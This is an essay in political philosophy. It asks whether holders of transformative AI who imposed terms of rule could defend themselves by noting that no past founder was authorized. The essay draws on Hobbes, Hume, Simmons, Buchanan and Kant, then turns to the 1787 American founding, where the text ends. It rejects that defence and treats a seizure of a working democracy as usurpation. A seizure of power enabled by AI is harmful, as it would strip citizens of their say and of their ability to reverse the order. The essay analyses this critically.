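# If no founder is ever authorized, is rule by a few holders of powerful AI no worse than past foundings?

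## Why no founder is authorized, and what has been concluded from it

A political founding is an act that sets the basic terms on which a government rules and does not draw its authority from the order it creates. The convention that drafted the United States Constitution in 1787 was carrying out a founding, and so were the American officials who drafted a constitution for occupied Japan in 1946. Philosophers and constitutional lawyers have argued for centuries about whether anybody can have the right to do this, since the institutions that normally grant political rights do not exist until the founding is over.

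Authorization is a grant of the right to found a government, made beforehand by someone entitled to make it. Legitimacy is the moral right to rule. Acceptance is the belief among a government's subjects that their rulers have this right. A dictator can have a good deal of acceptance without any legitimacy.

Transformative AI would be AI able to do most work that now needs skilled people, including security and military work. If it arrives, the people who decide what the most capable AI systems will and will not do (the AI holders) might be able to set terms of rule for everybody else. They could argue that no founder of any existing state had authorization either, so they would be doing nothing worse than the founders schoolchildren learn to admire. There are good reasons to accept the first half of that defence.

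### The regress

A warden may issue a parking fine because a local regulation lets her, the council may make the regulation because a statute lets it, and the legislature may pass the statute because the constitution gives it that power. Loughlin (2017), in *On Constituent Power*, describes how the jurist Hans Kelsen based his theory of law on such chains, in which a rule counts as law only if a higher rule authorizes somebody to make it. The chain has to end at the first constitution. Its makers could not have drawn their power from it, because it did not yet exist, and no higher rule stands behind it. Kelsen left open who authorized the founding rule, saying that legal science can only presuppose that rule and that the question belongs to politics.

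If an earlier authority gave the founders their right, the same question arises about that authority's own founder. Louis XVI summoned the Estates General, which had not met since 1614, to levy emergency funds. On 17 June 1789, as Columbia College's *The French Revolution* recounts, representatives of the Third Estate (everyone who was neither clergy nor nobility) turned it into a sovereign National Assembly. The king had not summoned them for that. Even if he had invited them to write a constitution, their right to do so would have been only as good as his right to grant it. He owed his throne to a line going back to Hugh Capet, and Hume, in *Of the Original Contract*, cites a French historian, the Comte de Boulainvilliers, for the view that Capet took the throne by the usual arts of usurpers and had the states recognize his title only once he was in possession.

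The traditional solution was that God authorizes the founder. Hume replies that if providence gives rulers their power, it gave power to Borgia as well as to Trajan, and a constable's commission is then as divine as a king's. If everyone who succeeds has this authorization, even a pirate, it cannot show which founders are rightful.

That leaves the people who will live under the new order as the apparent source of authority, and modern constitutions are usually drafted in their name. But somebody has to say who the people are, and the founding itself settles that. Emmanuel-Joseph Sieyès, the French clergyman whose pamphlet *What Is the Third Estate?* reportedly sold 30,000 copies in three weeks in January 1789, defined a nation as a body of associates living under a common law and represented by the same legislature. By this definition the nobles were not in the nation, because they had legal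 privileges of their own and deputies who sat apart. Sieyès wanted the revolution to create a common law and a common legislature, but he was already using them to decide who was entitled to create them.

Holding a vote does not solve the problem of authorization. Colón-Ríos, Hausteiner and colleagues (2021) point out in *Constituent power and its institutions* that even a referendum depends on representatives who choose the question and decide who can vote. If those representatives were elected earlier, someone had to decide who could vote in that election too.

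Leijssenaar, in *Constituent Power and the Boundary Problem*, thinks the debate seems insoluble because theorists usually conflate the people, which is an entity, with the power to constitute. He adds that "the people" is ambiguous. It can mean a community lasting over generations, the individuals alive now, or even those whom a political order excludes. Clearing up these confusions would probably resolve some disputes. But a founder seeking authorization needs a definite group with the power to grant it, and distinguishing the people from the power does not identify that group.

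Sieyès called the nation's power to make a constitution constituent power, and distinguished it from the powers that a legislature, a court or a king holds under a constitution. These bodies cannot change the terms on which they hold their powers, but the nation can change those terms whenever it likes. The idea does not stop the regress, because it gives no way to recognize when the nation has granted authority. Joseph de Maistre, an early critic quoted by Loughlin, complained that the people were a sovereign unable to exercise their sovereignty. They act only through representatives, and the representatives' authority was what needed explaining.

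In practice anyone can claim to speak for the people. Napoleon announced in 1804 that he was the constituent power. Verdugo (2023), in *Is it time to abandon the theory of constituent power?*, finds that the theory was used in the rise of Pinochet's constitution in Chile and in Hugo Chávez's project in Venezuela, and he denies that leaders who erode democracy in its name are abusing it. In its conventional form the theory gives the people unlimited power outside all law, which is compatible with such uses. Some defenders have responded by adding democratic conditions for a genuine exercise of constituent power. Andrew Arato and Gábor Halmai, for example, deny on such grounds that Hungary's 2011 constitution expresses the constituent power of Hungarian society. That seems reasonable, but the argument then relies entirely on the democratic conditions and no longer on an original grant of authority.

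### Bad beginnings: Hobbes and Hume

The regress is a logical argument that would hold even if every founder had acted justly. Thomas Hobbes and David Hume added the historical claim that most founders did not.

Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, when the English civil wars had left many of his readers wondering whether they owed obedience to the side that had won. In the book's closing section, *A Review, and Conclusion*, he complains that rulers insist on justifying the war that first brought them to power. If the right of English kings depended on the goodness of William the Conqueror's cause and on direct descent from him, there would perhaps be no duty of obedience anywhere in the world, and every successful rebel could use the same defence. He writes that there is "scarce a Common-wealth in the world, whose beginnings can in conscience be ..."

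Hobbes grounds authority in an exchange of obedience for protection rather than in a rightful founding. A person becomes a conqueror's subject when he is free to submit and does so, in words or by some other sufficient sign, such as living openly under the conqueror's protection. Victory alone is not enough. A prisoner kept in chains has been overcome but not conquered, and may still escape if he can. Submission also concerns only the future. Hobbes thinks a conqueror who demands that people approve of his past actions as well is sowing the seeds of his own state's death.

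Hobbes comes closest to calling all governments equal when he remarks that "tyranny" means the same as "sovereignty", except that whoever uses the word is angry with the sovereign. But he concludes from bad origins only that origins have no bearing on whether people should obey. Other things do have a bearing. Ordinary subjects may go over to a new power once the old one can no longer protect them, and a state without an absolute lawmaking power is badly made and liable to dissolve. Hobbes therefore thought some states better than others, though few modern readers would choose the one he thought best. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hobbes's Moral and Political Philosophy* summarizes his view as the claim that we ought to submit to an absolute sovereign, undivided and unlimited.

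Hume wrote about a century later, against one party that traced government to God and another that traced it to an original contract between the people and their ruler. To answer the contract party, he argued from history that almost all governments that exist, or that have left any record, began in usurpation or conquest or both. (Strictly, usurpation means wrongly displacing a legitimate authority, but Hume uses the word loosely and groups it with conquest as "force".) Even in the Revolution of 1688, which the contract party held up as its model, a majority of seven hundred men changed the succession to the crown for nearly ten million people, and the law then punished anyone who refused the new king. Hume did not doubt that most of the ten million were content, but the decision had not been left to them.

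He allowed one exception, in the remote past. People were roughly equal in strength, and a single man has only his own limbs and courage to rely on, so nobody could have ruled without the agreement of the rest. Fleets and armies came later, and they require a government that people already obey.

From all this Hume concluded that consent is "the best and most sacred" foundation a government can have, but so rare that there must be another. He thought this other foundation was need, since society cannot survive without magistrates, and magistrates can do nothing if people do not obey them. Promises bind us for the same sort of reason, so he saw nothing to gain by tracing obedience back to a promise. He held that long possession usually settles which ruler people should obey, and he compared this with ownership of land. The title to any estate, if followed back far enough, leads to fraud or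 injustice, yet we leave today's owner alone because such inquiries would do society too much harm.

Hume still thought some governments were better than others. He says disputes over succession are "much less dangerous" in a free government, and he can think of nothing more unhappy than a despotism in which every vacancy has to be filled by force or election. He also didn't think the bad record of past foundings justified new ones, for "violent innovations no individual is entitled to make." But he writes that when government has dissolved altogether, every wise man hopes to see a general at the head of an obedient army quickly seize power, since the multitude is unfit to choose. An ambitious founder could quote that passage in his own defense, though it covers only a collapse that has already happened and gives him no right to cause one.

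### The levelling inference

Hobbes and Hume thus supply materials for a defence of the AI holders without supplying the defence itself. What it still needs is the step from "no founder was authorized" to "all foundings are equally illegitimate", which can be called the levelling inference. The whole argument would go like this:

1. A founder has authorization only if someone entitled to grant the right to found granted it beforehand.
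2. No founder meets this condition, because every possible grantor either needs a grant in turn, or gives the same grant to everyone, or does not exist as a definite group until the founding has defined it.
3. A founding without authorization is illegitimate, and nothing else about it, such as who took part or what happened afterwards, makes it more or less so.
4. Therefore all foundings are equally illegitimate.
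5. AI holders who used transformative AI to set the terms of rule would be founders without authorization.
6. Therefore their rule would be no less legitimate than the rule of those who founded existing states, and in that respect no worse.

This argument is reconstructed from the regress, from what Hobbes and Hume wrote about origins, and from a third premise that neither of them held. The argument depends most on premise 3, which is also the target of the main objections. The qualification at the end of line 6 is needed too, because two regimes with equally little right to rule may differ enormously in how many people they kill.

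A Hobbesian could defend the AI holders with a shorter argument that does not need premise 3. Once the holders had won and were protecting people who had submitted to them, those people would owe them obedience, whether or not anyone approved of how the holders had gained power. But this argument concerns what subjects owe to a power already in place, so it does not give the holders any right to take power.

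### Four measures

Whether premise 3 is true depends on whether foundings differ in ways that should affect how we judge them. Four possible differences serve as the measures for both the historical foundings (Philadelphia in 1787, France in 1799, Japan in 1946, South Africa in the 1990s) and those involving AI.

Inclusiveness depends on how many of the people who will live under an order had a say in it, how much of a say they had, and who was excluded. When a block of flats adopts house rules, the owners may meet without the tenants, or everyone may attend but only be able to accept or reject a finished text. Even a large meeting can exclude most of the people affected. Hume estimated that in Athens, the most extensive democracy he knew of, not even a tenth of those who had to obey the laws had ever voted on one, counting women, slaves and foreigners.

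Reversibility is the extent to which people can later amend, replace or leave an order without unbearable hardship. A gym membership that ends with a month's notice is reversible, but one with a cancellation fee larger than the member's savings is not, even if the contract has a clause on leaving. Hume thought that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is about as free to emigrate as a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep is to leave it by jumping into the ocean.

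Uptake is the later acceptance and use of an order by people who did not make it. When an office brings in a new booking system, the test is whether staff keep using it after the managers stop insisting, or go back to the paper diary. Hobbes and Hume disagree about what counts as evidence of acceptance. For Hobbes, living openly under a ruler's protection already amounts to submission. Hume imagines a usurper whose garrisons are so well placed that nobody murmurs for ten or twelve years, and he denies that the people have consented. When their old prince returns, they receive him with joy. Hume seems to be right, so quiet is little evidence of free acceptance unless people could have protested without being ruined for it.

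The last measure, enforcement power, covers the founders' ability to impose the order on those who refuse it and the number of willing people they need to do so. A landlord evicting a tenant has traditionally needed a court, a bailiff and a locksmith, any of whom might refuse to help, but a landlord with an electronic lock needs only a phone. For most of history, political founders have also needed people whose help they could not count on. Kingston University's *David Hume*, a synopsis of four of his essays, quotes Hume's remark that a single man's "bodily force can reach but a small way" and that anything beyond this depends on other people's opinions. In his essay on the contract, Hume writes that the people who serve a usurper may wish for his fall but stay obedient because none of them knows what the others are thinking. If they find out, his rule can collapse quickly. The Roman emperor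 Pertinax had the recognition of the senate and the cheers of the populace, but his guards had submitted to him unwillingly. He died when they mutinied, and they put the empire up for sale.

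## Whether lacking authorization makes foundings equal

Suppose none of the restaurants on a street has a licence, but one has a clean kitchen and in another the cook knowingly serves rotten meat. The restaurants are equally unlicensed, but it still matters where you eat. A shared defect makes things equal only if nothing else is relevant to judging them. The third premise of the levelling inference is that nothing else is relevant to judging foundings.

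Founders who lack authorization are all equally illegitimate if the right to rule is a status like marriage, which a person either has or lacks, and only a prior grant can confer it. But we would learn little from this about how the founders behaved, just as we learn little about how two men treat their neighbours from knowing that both are unmarried.

People who say that no founder is ever authorized usually mean more than that. They may mean that no founding gives anyone a duty to obey, or that all foundings are equally wrong. Or they may be accusing people who live under one unauthorized founding of having no standing to object to the next. Each claim needs its own argument, and someone could be right about the duty to obey but wrong about the rest.

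### The duty to obey

In *Justification and Legitimacy*, the philosopher A. John Simmons (1999) agrees with much of what a leveller would say. He defines a legitimate state as one with an exclusive right to impose duties on its subjects, to have them obey, and to coerce them if they don't. Following John Locke, he thinks a state can acquire this right over a person only through its actual dealings with her, above all through her free and informed consent. Hardly anyone has given such consent, so he concludes that no existing state is legitimate with respect to even a majority of its subjects.

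He then denies that this makes all states equally bad. Illegitimate states differ in how widely and how severely they violate rights, and while some are "hopelessly evil", others are decent and benevolent. He can hold both views because he separates two questions that he thinks most recent philosophers have treated as one. A state is legitimate if it has a right to rule you in particular. It is justified if having a state of its kind is morally acceptable and better for people than any realistic way of living without a state. A business may be efficient, generous and useful to its willing customers, but that doesn't entitle it to sign you up without your consent and send you a bill. In the same way, a good state may deserve support from people it has no right to rule.

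Simmons's distinction between ruling well and having a right to rule counts against new founders as well as old ones. His example is a benevolent dictatorship, which might rule well but lack the right to rule. Founders therefore cannot acquire that right by promising to rule well.

Even legitimacy comes in degrees on this account, at least across a whole population. A state is either fully legitimate or fully illegitimate with respect to each individual, but it may be legitimate for some of its subjects and not others. An order that a third of the people had freely consented to would therefore be more legitimate than one that nobody had consented to. Simmons says that states become more legitimate as they come closer to being voluntary associations. He suggests changes such as several classes of citizenship, a status for residents who do not want to be citizens, help with emigrating and resettling,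 and a more formal occasion for choosing. These changes improve inclusiveness and reversibility, and they increase legitimacy itself, even on a theory under which every existing state falls short.

People's later acceptance of a founding can count in its favour only to the extent that they were free and informed when they gave it. Many social scientists, following Max Weber, call a regime legitimate when its subjects believe in its right to rule, but Simmons objects that a state could then manufacture its own legitimacy by indoctrination or mind control. People have often felt obligated to rulers whose only claim on them was irresistible power.

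If Simmons is right that no founding has created a general duty to obey, a new founder's subjects will owe him no obedience either. The founder may also do wrong by displacing the old state, since Simmons thinks we have moral reason not to undermine a justified state even if it is illegitimate. Course notes from De Anza College quote Simmons on philosophical anarchists, who deny that existing states are legitimate but don't necessarily want to abolish them. He writes that they see good reasons not to oppose or disrupt at least some kinds of illegitimate state.

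The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the anarchist Gerard Casey's claim that all states are criminal organizations, "not just the obviously totalitarian or repressive ones", and comments that such sweeping generalizations are difficult to support. Even if Casey is right, it doesn't follow that all states are equally bad. Shoplifting and murder are both crimes, but shoplifting is not as bad as murder.

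Many philosophers think Simmons asks too much. For John Rawls, political power is legitimate when rulers exercise it under a constitution whose essentials reasonable citizens might be expected to endorse, whether or not anyone has consented. Simmons replies that Rawls builds a willingness to cooperate politically into his idea of a reasonable person, so that a pacifist who wants nothing to do with states counts as unreasonable and is subject to an authority that cannot be justified to her in her own terms. In *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, Fives argues against Simmons that legitimate authority has several grounds, including distributive justice. He also argues that other reasons can defeat even a voluntary obligation, such as one to an unjust regime.

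We can assess the levelling inference without settling this dispute, because on either view states differ morally for reasons other than authorization. If Simmons is right, existing states lack the right to rule, but some are still worse than others. If Rawls or Fives is right, some states have the right to rule and others don't, although none of their founders was authorized.

### Degrees of wrong

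Simmons mostly judges states as they now are. Allen Buchanan's *Political Legitimacy and Democracy* (2002) is a better guide to judging the taking of power itself. Buchanan thinks philosophers have worried too much about whether we owe governments obedience. He grants that virtually no government has a right to be obeyed. But people can have excellent reasons to keep the law without owing obedience to anyone, for example because it forbids killing, which is wrong anyway. He would rather ask when someone is morally justified in wielding political power, which he defines as attempting to be the only one who makes, applies and enforces the laws in a territory. Buchanan calls this justification "legitimacy", so he claims less for a state by calling it legitimate than Simmons does.

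Buchanan sets three basic conditions for legitimacy, none of which requires a prior grant of the right to rule. The ruler must do a credible job of protecting at least the most basic human rights of everyone under his rule, he must do so by means that respect those rights, and he must not have come to power by wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* lists Buchanan among the philosophers who define legitimacy as a kind of minimal justice.

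Buchanan argues that a ruler can do without authorization. Everyone has a duty, he says, to help ensure that all people have access to institutions that protect their basic rights, provided the cost isn't excessive. If a man could prevent a murder by signalling to a nearby policeman, at no risk or inconvenience to himself, and did nothing, nobody would believe him if he said he regarded the victim as his equal. Buchanan infers that the duty to help belongs to justice and follows from the equal concern and respect we owe to persons. He adds that nobody has a right not to be coerced into fulfilling such a duty when coercion is necessary. Since institutions that protect rights need somebody to wield political power, a ruler who makes people do their share does not violate their rights merely by coercing them. The ruler might still violate their rights in other ways, which the three conditions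 are meant to exclude.

A libertarian would object that helping to protect other people's rights is charity, which nobody may force us to give. Buchanan replies that someone who could prevent a violation with little burden to themselves, but doesn't, wrongs the victim by treating their most basic interests as if they hardly mattered. This is convincing in the case of the policeman. It is less convincing when the help consists of taxes for a large state, where much depends on what counts as an excessive burden.

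Buchanan also uses the regress to argue against the idea that consent could authorize rulers. Saying "aye" in an assembly counts as consent only under conventions that somebody must already have been justified in imposing.

Judged by these conditions, foundings are not equally wrong. Of two founders without authorization, one may protect people's rights while the other runs torture chambers. They can also differ in whether they could have asked the people first. Buchanan requires democratic authorization wherever institutions make it possible, because rulers make laws for their equals and owe them an answer to why they should rule rather than others. Giving everyone an equal say in choosing the rulers is the best answer he can find, although he admits that it is incomplete, since even in a democracy judges and police officers have powers that other citizens lack.

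Where a state has collapsed or was never democratic, Buchanan thinks a ruler who meets the three conditions can have "minimal" legitimacy and should help build the institutions needed for a democratic choice. He admits that conscientious people may take opposite sides in the conflict because they make different predictions about which armed group deserves support. Jeremy Waldron has pointed out that it may help if one group already has more backing than its rivals, but that is not a sufficient reason to support it once a vote is possible without excessive risk to people's basic rights.

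The claim that no founder ever had authorization covers both founders who had no institutions through which to seek it and founders who had a working electorate and chose not to ask it. The regress does not remove this difference, because an election can give millions of people a say they would otherwise lack, even though it cannot give anyone an ultimate title to rule.

Buchanan's condition about usurpation matters most when the displaced rulers were running a working democracy. He defends it against a rival theory by Christopher Wellman, who justifies the state by the protection it gives people from peril. Buchanan objects that, on this theory, a government would count as legitimate even if it had come to power by unjustly overthrowing a legitimate one. Suppose a general deposes an elected government and then protects basic rights exactly as well as it did. Judged only by protection, the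 two governments are equal. But the general has taken from every citizen a say they already had, which a founder who restores order in a collapsed state does not do.

The general has also removed one of the citizens' reasons for obeying the law. Buchanan thinks that citizens of a democracy who break its laws without a weighty reason fail to respect each other as equals, but breaking a general's decrees doesn't show that disrespect. The citizens can also no longer dismiss their rulers peacefully if the protection gets worse, and the general himself judges whether it has.

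A ruler who overthrows a democracy cannot defend himself by pointing out that it began in conquest. On Buchanan's account, the democracy's legitimacy depends on how it protects rights and whether its citizens authorize it now. The condition about usurpation does not restart the regress of authorization, because it requires only that a ruler did not wrongly displace someone legitimate. The first ruler of a territory meets it automatically because there was nobody to displace. For holders of powerful AI in a functioning democracy, this is likely to be the hardest of the three conditions to meet.

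Buchanan's condition is clear about the person who deposes a legitimate ruler, but less clear about a successor who later inherits the office peacefully. If the taint of usurpation lasted forever, there might be hardly a clean government in the world, given Hume's history of conquests. If it disappeared at the first succession, a usurper could remove it by handing over to his deputy. Uptake and reversibility suggest a sensible rule between these extremes, on which the taint fades as people who are able to reject the order choose to keep it.

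The other difficulty concerns a founder who claims he would protect rights better than the democracy he means to replace. Buchanan says his case for democracy must assume either that democracy can produce laws that protect everyone's basic interests or that an equal say is worth some loss of protection. He relies on the first assumption because he finds the second harder to support and thinks opponents of democracy have not made a convincing case against the first. A founder who really could protect rights better would expose a weakness in this argument. But he would still be a usurper if the democracy was doing a credible job, because Buchanan's condition makes no exception for more competent usurpers.

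Someone who thinks all unauthorized foundings are equally illegitimate can still reply that cruelty and usurpation are further wrongs that don't make a founding more illegitimate. That may be right if "illegitimate" only names a status that a founding either has or lacks. But then two foundings can be equally illegitimate even though one is worse, because of those further wrongs.

### Who may object

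Suppose a British minister denounces a small group for seizing power, and a member of the group asks him how the Normans came to rule England. The member is suggesting that people whose own government began in conquest have no right to complain when someone else seizes power.

A state that still profits from a conquest, refuses to make amends and then denounces conquerors is being hypocritical. But what the minister says about the group may still be entirely accurate.

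Hume's comparison with land helps here. A homeowner whose title goes back to a medieval fraud can still call the police when a burglar climbs through her window. If anyone has a better claim to the house, it is the defrauded person's heirs, and the burglar isn't one of them. Similarly, if a state acquired its territory by conquest, the descendants of the conquered may have a serious grievance against it. A new group that takes over the whole country returns nothing to them and gives them a second grievance.

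The main complaints come from the people whom the new founders intend to rule, not from governments, and they don't depend on how the people's state began. Buchanan explains that human rights protect interests that matter for the sake of the individual who has them, so a person whose rights someone violates can accuse the violator of wronging *her*, whether or not her government was ever authorized. Buchanan also regards governments as agents of the people, with no rights of their own, not even a right to obedience. If he is right, the complaint about an overthrown democracy belongs to its citizens, and a flaw in the government's claim to rule does not affect it.

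An illegitimate government may also be entitled to resist a seizure of power. Simmons, discussing a different question, says that anyone may justifiably do certain things, such as restrain a would-be rapist. He thinks that even the government of the Third Reich was justified in punishing rapists, although its existence was unjustified and it had no right to rule. By the same reasoning, a state with a shameful origin may stop people from forcing others under their rule.

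The accusation of hypocrisy does oblige the critics to be consistent. If they blame new founders for shutting people out or making their rule permanent, they should be ready to judge their own political order by the same standards and fix it where it fails.

### Violence in every founding

Legal theorists had a version of this dispute in the early 1990s, after the Cardozo Law Review published *Force of Law* by the French philosopher Jacques Derrida. Derrida argued that the act that founds a legal order is a *coup de force*, a stroke of force that no earlier law could have justified. By force he meant speech as well as soldiers. An utterance is "performative" when it brings about what it states, as "I declare this meeting open" does. Founders who announce that they speak for a people similarly create the authority they claim. Derrida calls this an interpretive violence, and says that it "in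 itself is neither just nor unjust".

The historian Dominick LaCapra, who contributed to the same symposium, and the philosopher Nancy Fraser (1991), in *The Force of Law*, objected that finding violence in every founding blurs the differences between foundings. Fraser asks in her subtitle whether the force of law is "metaphysical or political". Violence that belongs to law as such is the same everywhere and no reform could remove it, but people could stop the violence of a particular institution, such as a police force that beats prisoners. A critic who concentrates on the first kind may have little to say about the second.

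Derrida's defenders answer that he was trying to make it possible to criticize the law. If no legal order has an ultimate ground, no ruler can rightly claim that his own law is justice itself, and people can always hold the law to a standard of justice that it has not yet met. On this reading, "neither just nor unjust" means only that no earlier law existed by which to judge the founding act, not that all foundings are equally unjust.

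The defenders seem right about what Derrida's sentence means, since it is close to the regress that Hans Kelsen described and doesn't support ranking all founders as equal. But Fraser and LaCapra have a point about what it leaves out. We can know that two foundings both contained interpretive violence without knowing which was worse, because a feature they share can't distinguish them. It also seems unwise to use the word "violence" both for declaring that one speaks for the people and for shooting the people who disagree.

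### Kant on beginnings in force

Immanuel Kant thought that even a founding by force could produce a binding order, though one that carried an obligation. According to Simmons's summary, Kant starts from the claim that everyone has rights that nobody can securely enjoy without a common coercive law. Each person therefore has a duty to leave the state of nature, meaning life without government, and enter a civil society. This argument does not depend on how a state has dealt with its subjects in the past.

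Kant therefore worried little about how governments began. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795) he expects a lawful order to begin in practice only through force. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) he thinks it futile to search for a government's historical beginning, and holds that the unlawful start of a successful revolution does not free people from the duty to obey the new rulers.

But in the same book, Kant also places a duty on those rulers. He used the "original contract" as an idea for testing a constitution, whether or not anyone had ever signed such a contract. Whoever holds power must bring the government into line with that idea, gradually if it cannot be done at once, until the state is a republic ruled by law and not by any particular person. Two foundings that both began in force can therefore differ a great deal, since one set of rulers may carry out these reforms and another may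 not.

Kant thought a ruler owes his subjects a better constitution. But Kant also let the ruler decide when to provide it, and gave subjects no right to resist one who never does. So it matters a great deal whether a political order can be reversed, especially when its rulers would rather put off reform.

Kant's argument also does not help someone who wants to replace an order that already works. The duty to enter a civil society applies to people who do not have one, and he firmly opposed overthrowing an existing constitution by force. Simmons adds that a duty to belong to *some* civil society would not show why you must obey the particular one that claims authority over you.

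### Comparing foundings without weights

Simmons, Buchanan and Kant give different reasons for ranking foundings, and people who accept all of them may still disagree about how much each one counts. Someone who cares mostly about having a say will weigh inclusiveness heavily, while someone who expects every founder to make mistakes will care more about reversibility. In some comparisons, though, the ranking is the same whatever the weights.

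Suppose we score two invented foundings from 0 to 10 on the four measures, with higher scores being better. The first gets 2 for inclusiveness, 1 for reversibility, 3 for uptake and 2 for enforcement power. The second gets 5, 4, 4 and 6. If we multiply each score by a weight (*a*, *b*, *c* and *d*) and add up the results, the second founding leads by 3*a* + 3*b* + *c* + 4*d*, which is positive as long as no weight is negative and at least one is above zero. The exact scores don't matter either. If one founding does better than another on every measure, it will rank higher under any way of combining the measures in which better scores raise the total.

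The rule assumes that people agree on which direction is better for each criterion. Agreement is fairly easy for inclusiveness, reversibility and free uptake, but harder for enforcement power, because a government that cannot enforce anything cannot protect anybody's rights. A founding should score lower for its founders' independence from other people rather than for enforcement power itself, since people whose help the founders need can refuse to take part in something monstrous. A reader who shares Hobbes's fear of disorder might still prefer founders whom nobody can obstruct. For that reader, the rule would not settle a comparison in which enforcement power favored one founding and the other three criteria favored another.

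Usurpation belongs on the list too. Two foundings could match on all four measures even though one replaced a collapsed state and the other a working democracy, and Buchanan gives good reason to think the second is worse.

Weights do matter in mixed cases. Suppose nine tenths of the adults in one country vote for a constitution that nobody can amend afterwards, while a small committee in a neighbouring country writes one that a simple majority can change at any time. If the first founding scores 8 for inclusiveness and 2 for reversibility, the second scores 3 and 7, and they score the same on everything else, the first leads by 5*a* − 5*b*. It therefore comes out ahead if inclusiveness counts for more than reversibility, and behind if it counts for less. People will have to argue about which counts for more, and they may never agree.

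Even such a stalemate would not show that the two foundings were equal. If they were exactly equal, any small improvement to one would make it the better of the two. But if the committee had consulted a few hundred more people before finishing its draft, that slight improvement would not have settled which founding was better. So a leveller cannot use hard cases to defend the claim that all foundings are equally illegitimate.

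The rule compares foundings in pairs, so anyone who says that a new founding is no worse than past ones has to say which past ones. A new founding could easily be no worse than the bloodiest conquest on record. Past founders are worth citing as examples only if they have a fairly good reputation, and the men who met in Philadelphia in 1787 have a better one than most.

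## Philadelphia, 1787–88: an unauthorized convention and the question of who took part

From 1781 the thirteen American states belonged to a loose union under a charter called the Articles of Confederation, which gave Congress no power to tax. Nyberg (2026), in *Who Authorizes the Authorizers*, quotes the resolution of 21 February 1787 in which Congress endorsed a convention for the "sole and express purpose" of revising this charter. The delegates therefore had authority from an existing body, but only to revise the old charter, and they wrote a new one.

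### What the delegates did with their instructions

Some delegates had wanted a new charter from the start. In *The Founding Revisited*, a review of Pauline Maier's history of the ratification, Klarman (2011) writes that James Madison arrived with a plan for a national government already prepared. Almost from the first day, the delegates ignored the limits that Congress and some state legislatures had set. Madison and his allies had kept quiet about their hope of scrapping the Articles because their states would probably not have appointed them otherwise. Patrick Henry, Virginia's most famous orator, declined his appointment because he "smelt a rat".

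The convention also forbade members to publish or repeat anything said in the debates without permission. A farmer who thought the delegates were revising the tax system could not find out that they were replacing the government, and so could not object until they had finished.

The states had appointed 74 delegates, according to *Constitutional Convention Statistics* from the study guide Shmoop, and 55 attended at some point. Rhode Island sent none. On 17 September 1787, 38 of the 41 delegates still present signed the Constitution, and a colleague signed for one more who had gone home. George Mason, Edmund Randolph and Elbridge Gerry stayed to the end but refused to sign. Robert Yates, John Lansing and Luther Martin had left earlier in protest. Nyberg counts sixteen of the 55 as declining to endorse the result, though some of them had left for personal reasons.

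### Nine states instead of thirteen

Under the Articles, an amendment needed the agreement of Congress and every state legislature. More than once, a single state had blocked a proposal to give Congress a source of revenue. Article VII of the new Constitution let it take effect among the ratifying states once conventions in nine states had approved it. *Population and Constitution-Making, 1774–1792* (Center for the Study of the American Constitution, 2022) explains the choice of nine. Seven states would have been a majority but might have held a minority of the people, and the Articles already required nine for important matters such as declaring war.

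The delegates acted like members of a club who cannot get the unanimous vote needed to change its rules, so they resign together and start a new club in the same building. Nobody has to join the new club, but the old one will hardly survive their departure, so the remaining members will be under pressure to follow. Klarman notes that the last states to ratify faced trade sanctions, the loss of federal military protection and exclusion from the decisions of the first Congress. New York's convention probably ratified only because ten states had already done so.

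Madison defended the procedure in *The Federalist*, the essays he wrote with Alexander Hamilton and John Jay in support of the Constitution. He argued that the old rule gave too much power to one stubborn state, and that opponents had not really pressed the objection. Zurn points out in *The Logic of Legitimacy* (2010) that neither argument shows that the procedure was legal. The legal scholars Bruce Ackerman and Neal Katyal argue in *Our Unconventional Founding* (1995) that the founders broke the law but made up for it by winning the support of one existing institution after another and by appealing to the voters.

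Congress, one of those institutions, sent the Constitution on to the states without approving or disapproving of it. When enough states had ratified, Congress declared the Constitution duly adopted and set a date for elections to the government that would replace it. Buchanan's condition against usurpation forbids wrongly deposing a legitimate ruler, and it is hard to accuse the convention of deposing a Congress that helped with the transition. The states that held out had a better complaint, because each lost its veto without consenting.

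### The state conventions

According to the table at ConCon.info, Delaware, New Jersey and Georgia ratified unanimously, with 30, 38 and 26 delegates, and the votes elsewhere included 46 to 23 in Pennsylvania, 128 to 40 in Connecticut, 63 to 11 in Maryland and 149 to 73 in South Carolina. In June 1788, New Hampshire became the ninth state to ratify. The closest votes among the large states, according to Klarman, were 187 to 168 in Massachusetts, 89 to 79 in Virginia and 30 to 27 in New York.

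If ten delegates in Massachusetts, six in Virginia and two in New York had changed sides, all three states would have rejected the Constitution. Klarman thinks the Union probably could not have succeeded without them. People were able to refuse, and in North Carolina and Rhode Island they did at first. Both states joined only after the new government was running. Rhode Island's legislature put the Constitution to a popular vote, which its supporters, the Federalists, boycotted, and it lost by 2,711 to 239.

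But the Federalists made refusal harder. Pennsylvania's assembly was about to adjourn, and opponents of a quick ratifying convention stayed away to deny it a quorum. A constable and his helpers dragged two of them into the chamber. Robert Whitehill, an opponent, estimated that not one Pennsylvanian in twenty had read the Constitution by then. Only twelve of the country's more than ninety newspapers and magazines printed significant criticism. In South Carolina, coastal districts with fewer than 29,000 people had 143 delegates, while the backcountry, with nearly four times as many people, had 93, so a coastal resident had about six times the representation of a backcountry one.

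The Federalists also insisted on a yes-or-no vote. George Mason had objected in Philadelphia that it was improper to tell the people to "take this or nothing". Many opponents thought the Constitution better than the Articles but wanted to amend it first, and a vote between the two texts gave them no way to express that. Klarman thinks the Federalists saw this clearly, and feared that a second convention would never produce so strong a national government.

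The Constitution's supporters still had to make concessions. In Massachusetts they won over wavering delegates by agreeing to recommend amendments. Madison, who had thought the lack of a bill of rights a minor defect at most, faced a hard election to the first Congress and promised voters that he would work for one. He won narrowly and kept his word. The opponents did not get the limits they most wanted on the federal government's powers to tax and to keep an army. But a few thousand Virginia voters had helped to bring about the Bill of Rights, which became part of the Constitution in December 1791.

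### How many people had a say

Historians cannot say exactly how many people voted for delegates to the state conventions, because there are no comprehensive voting records for the period before 1825, according to Mapping Early American Elections, a project that collects early returns. Eligibility is clearer. According to the encyclopedia entry *Constitution, Ratification of*, every state restricted the vote, but a majority of white adult men could vote for delegates. Eight states loosened their usual voting rules for these elections.

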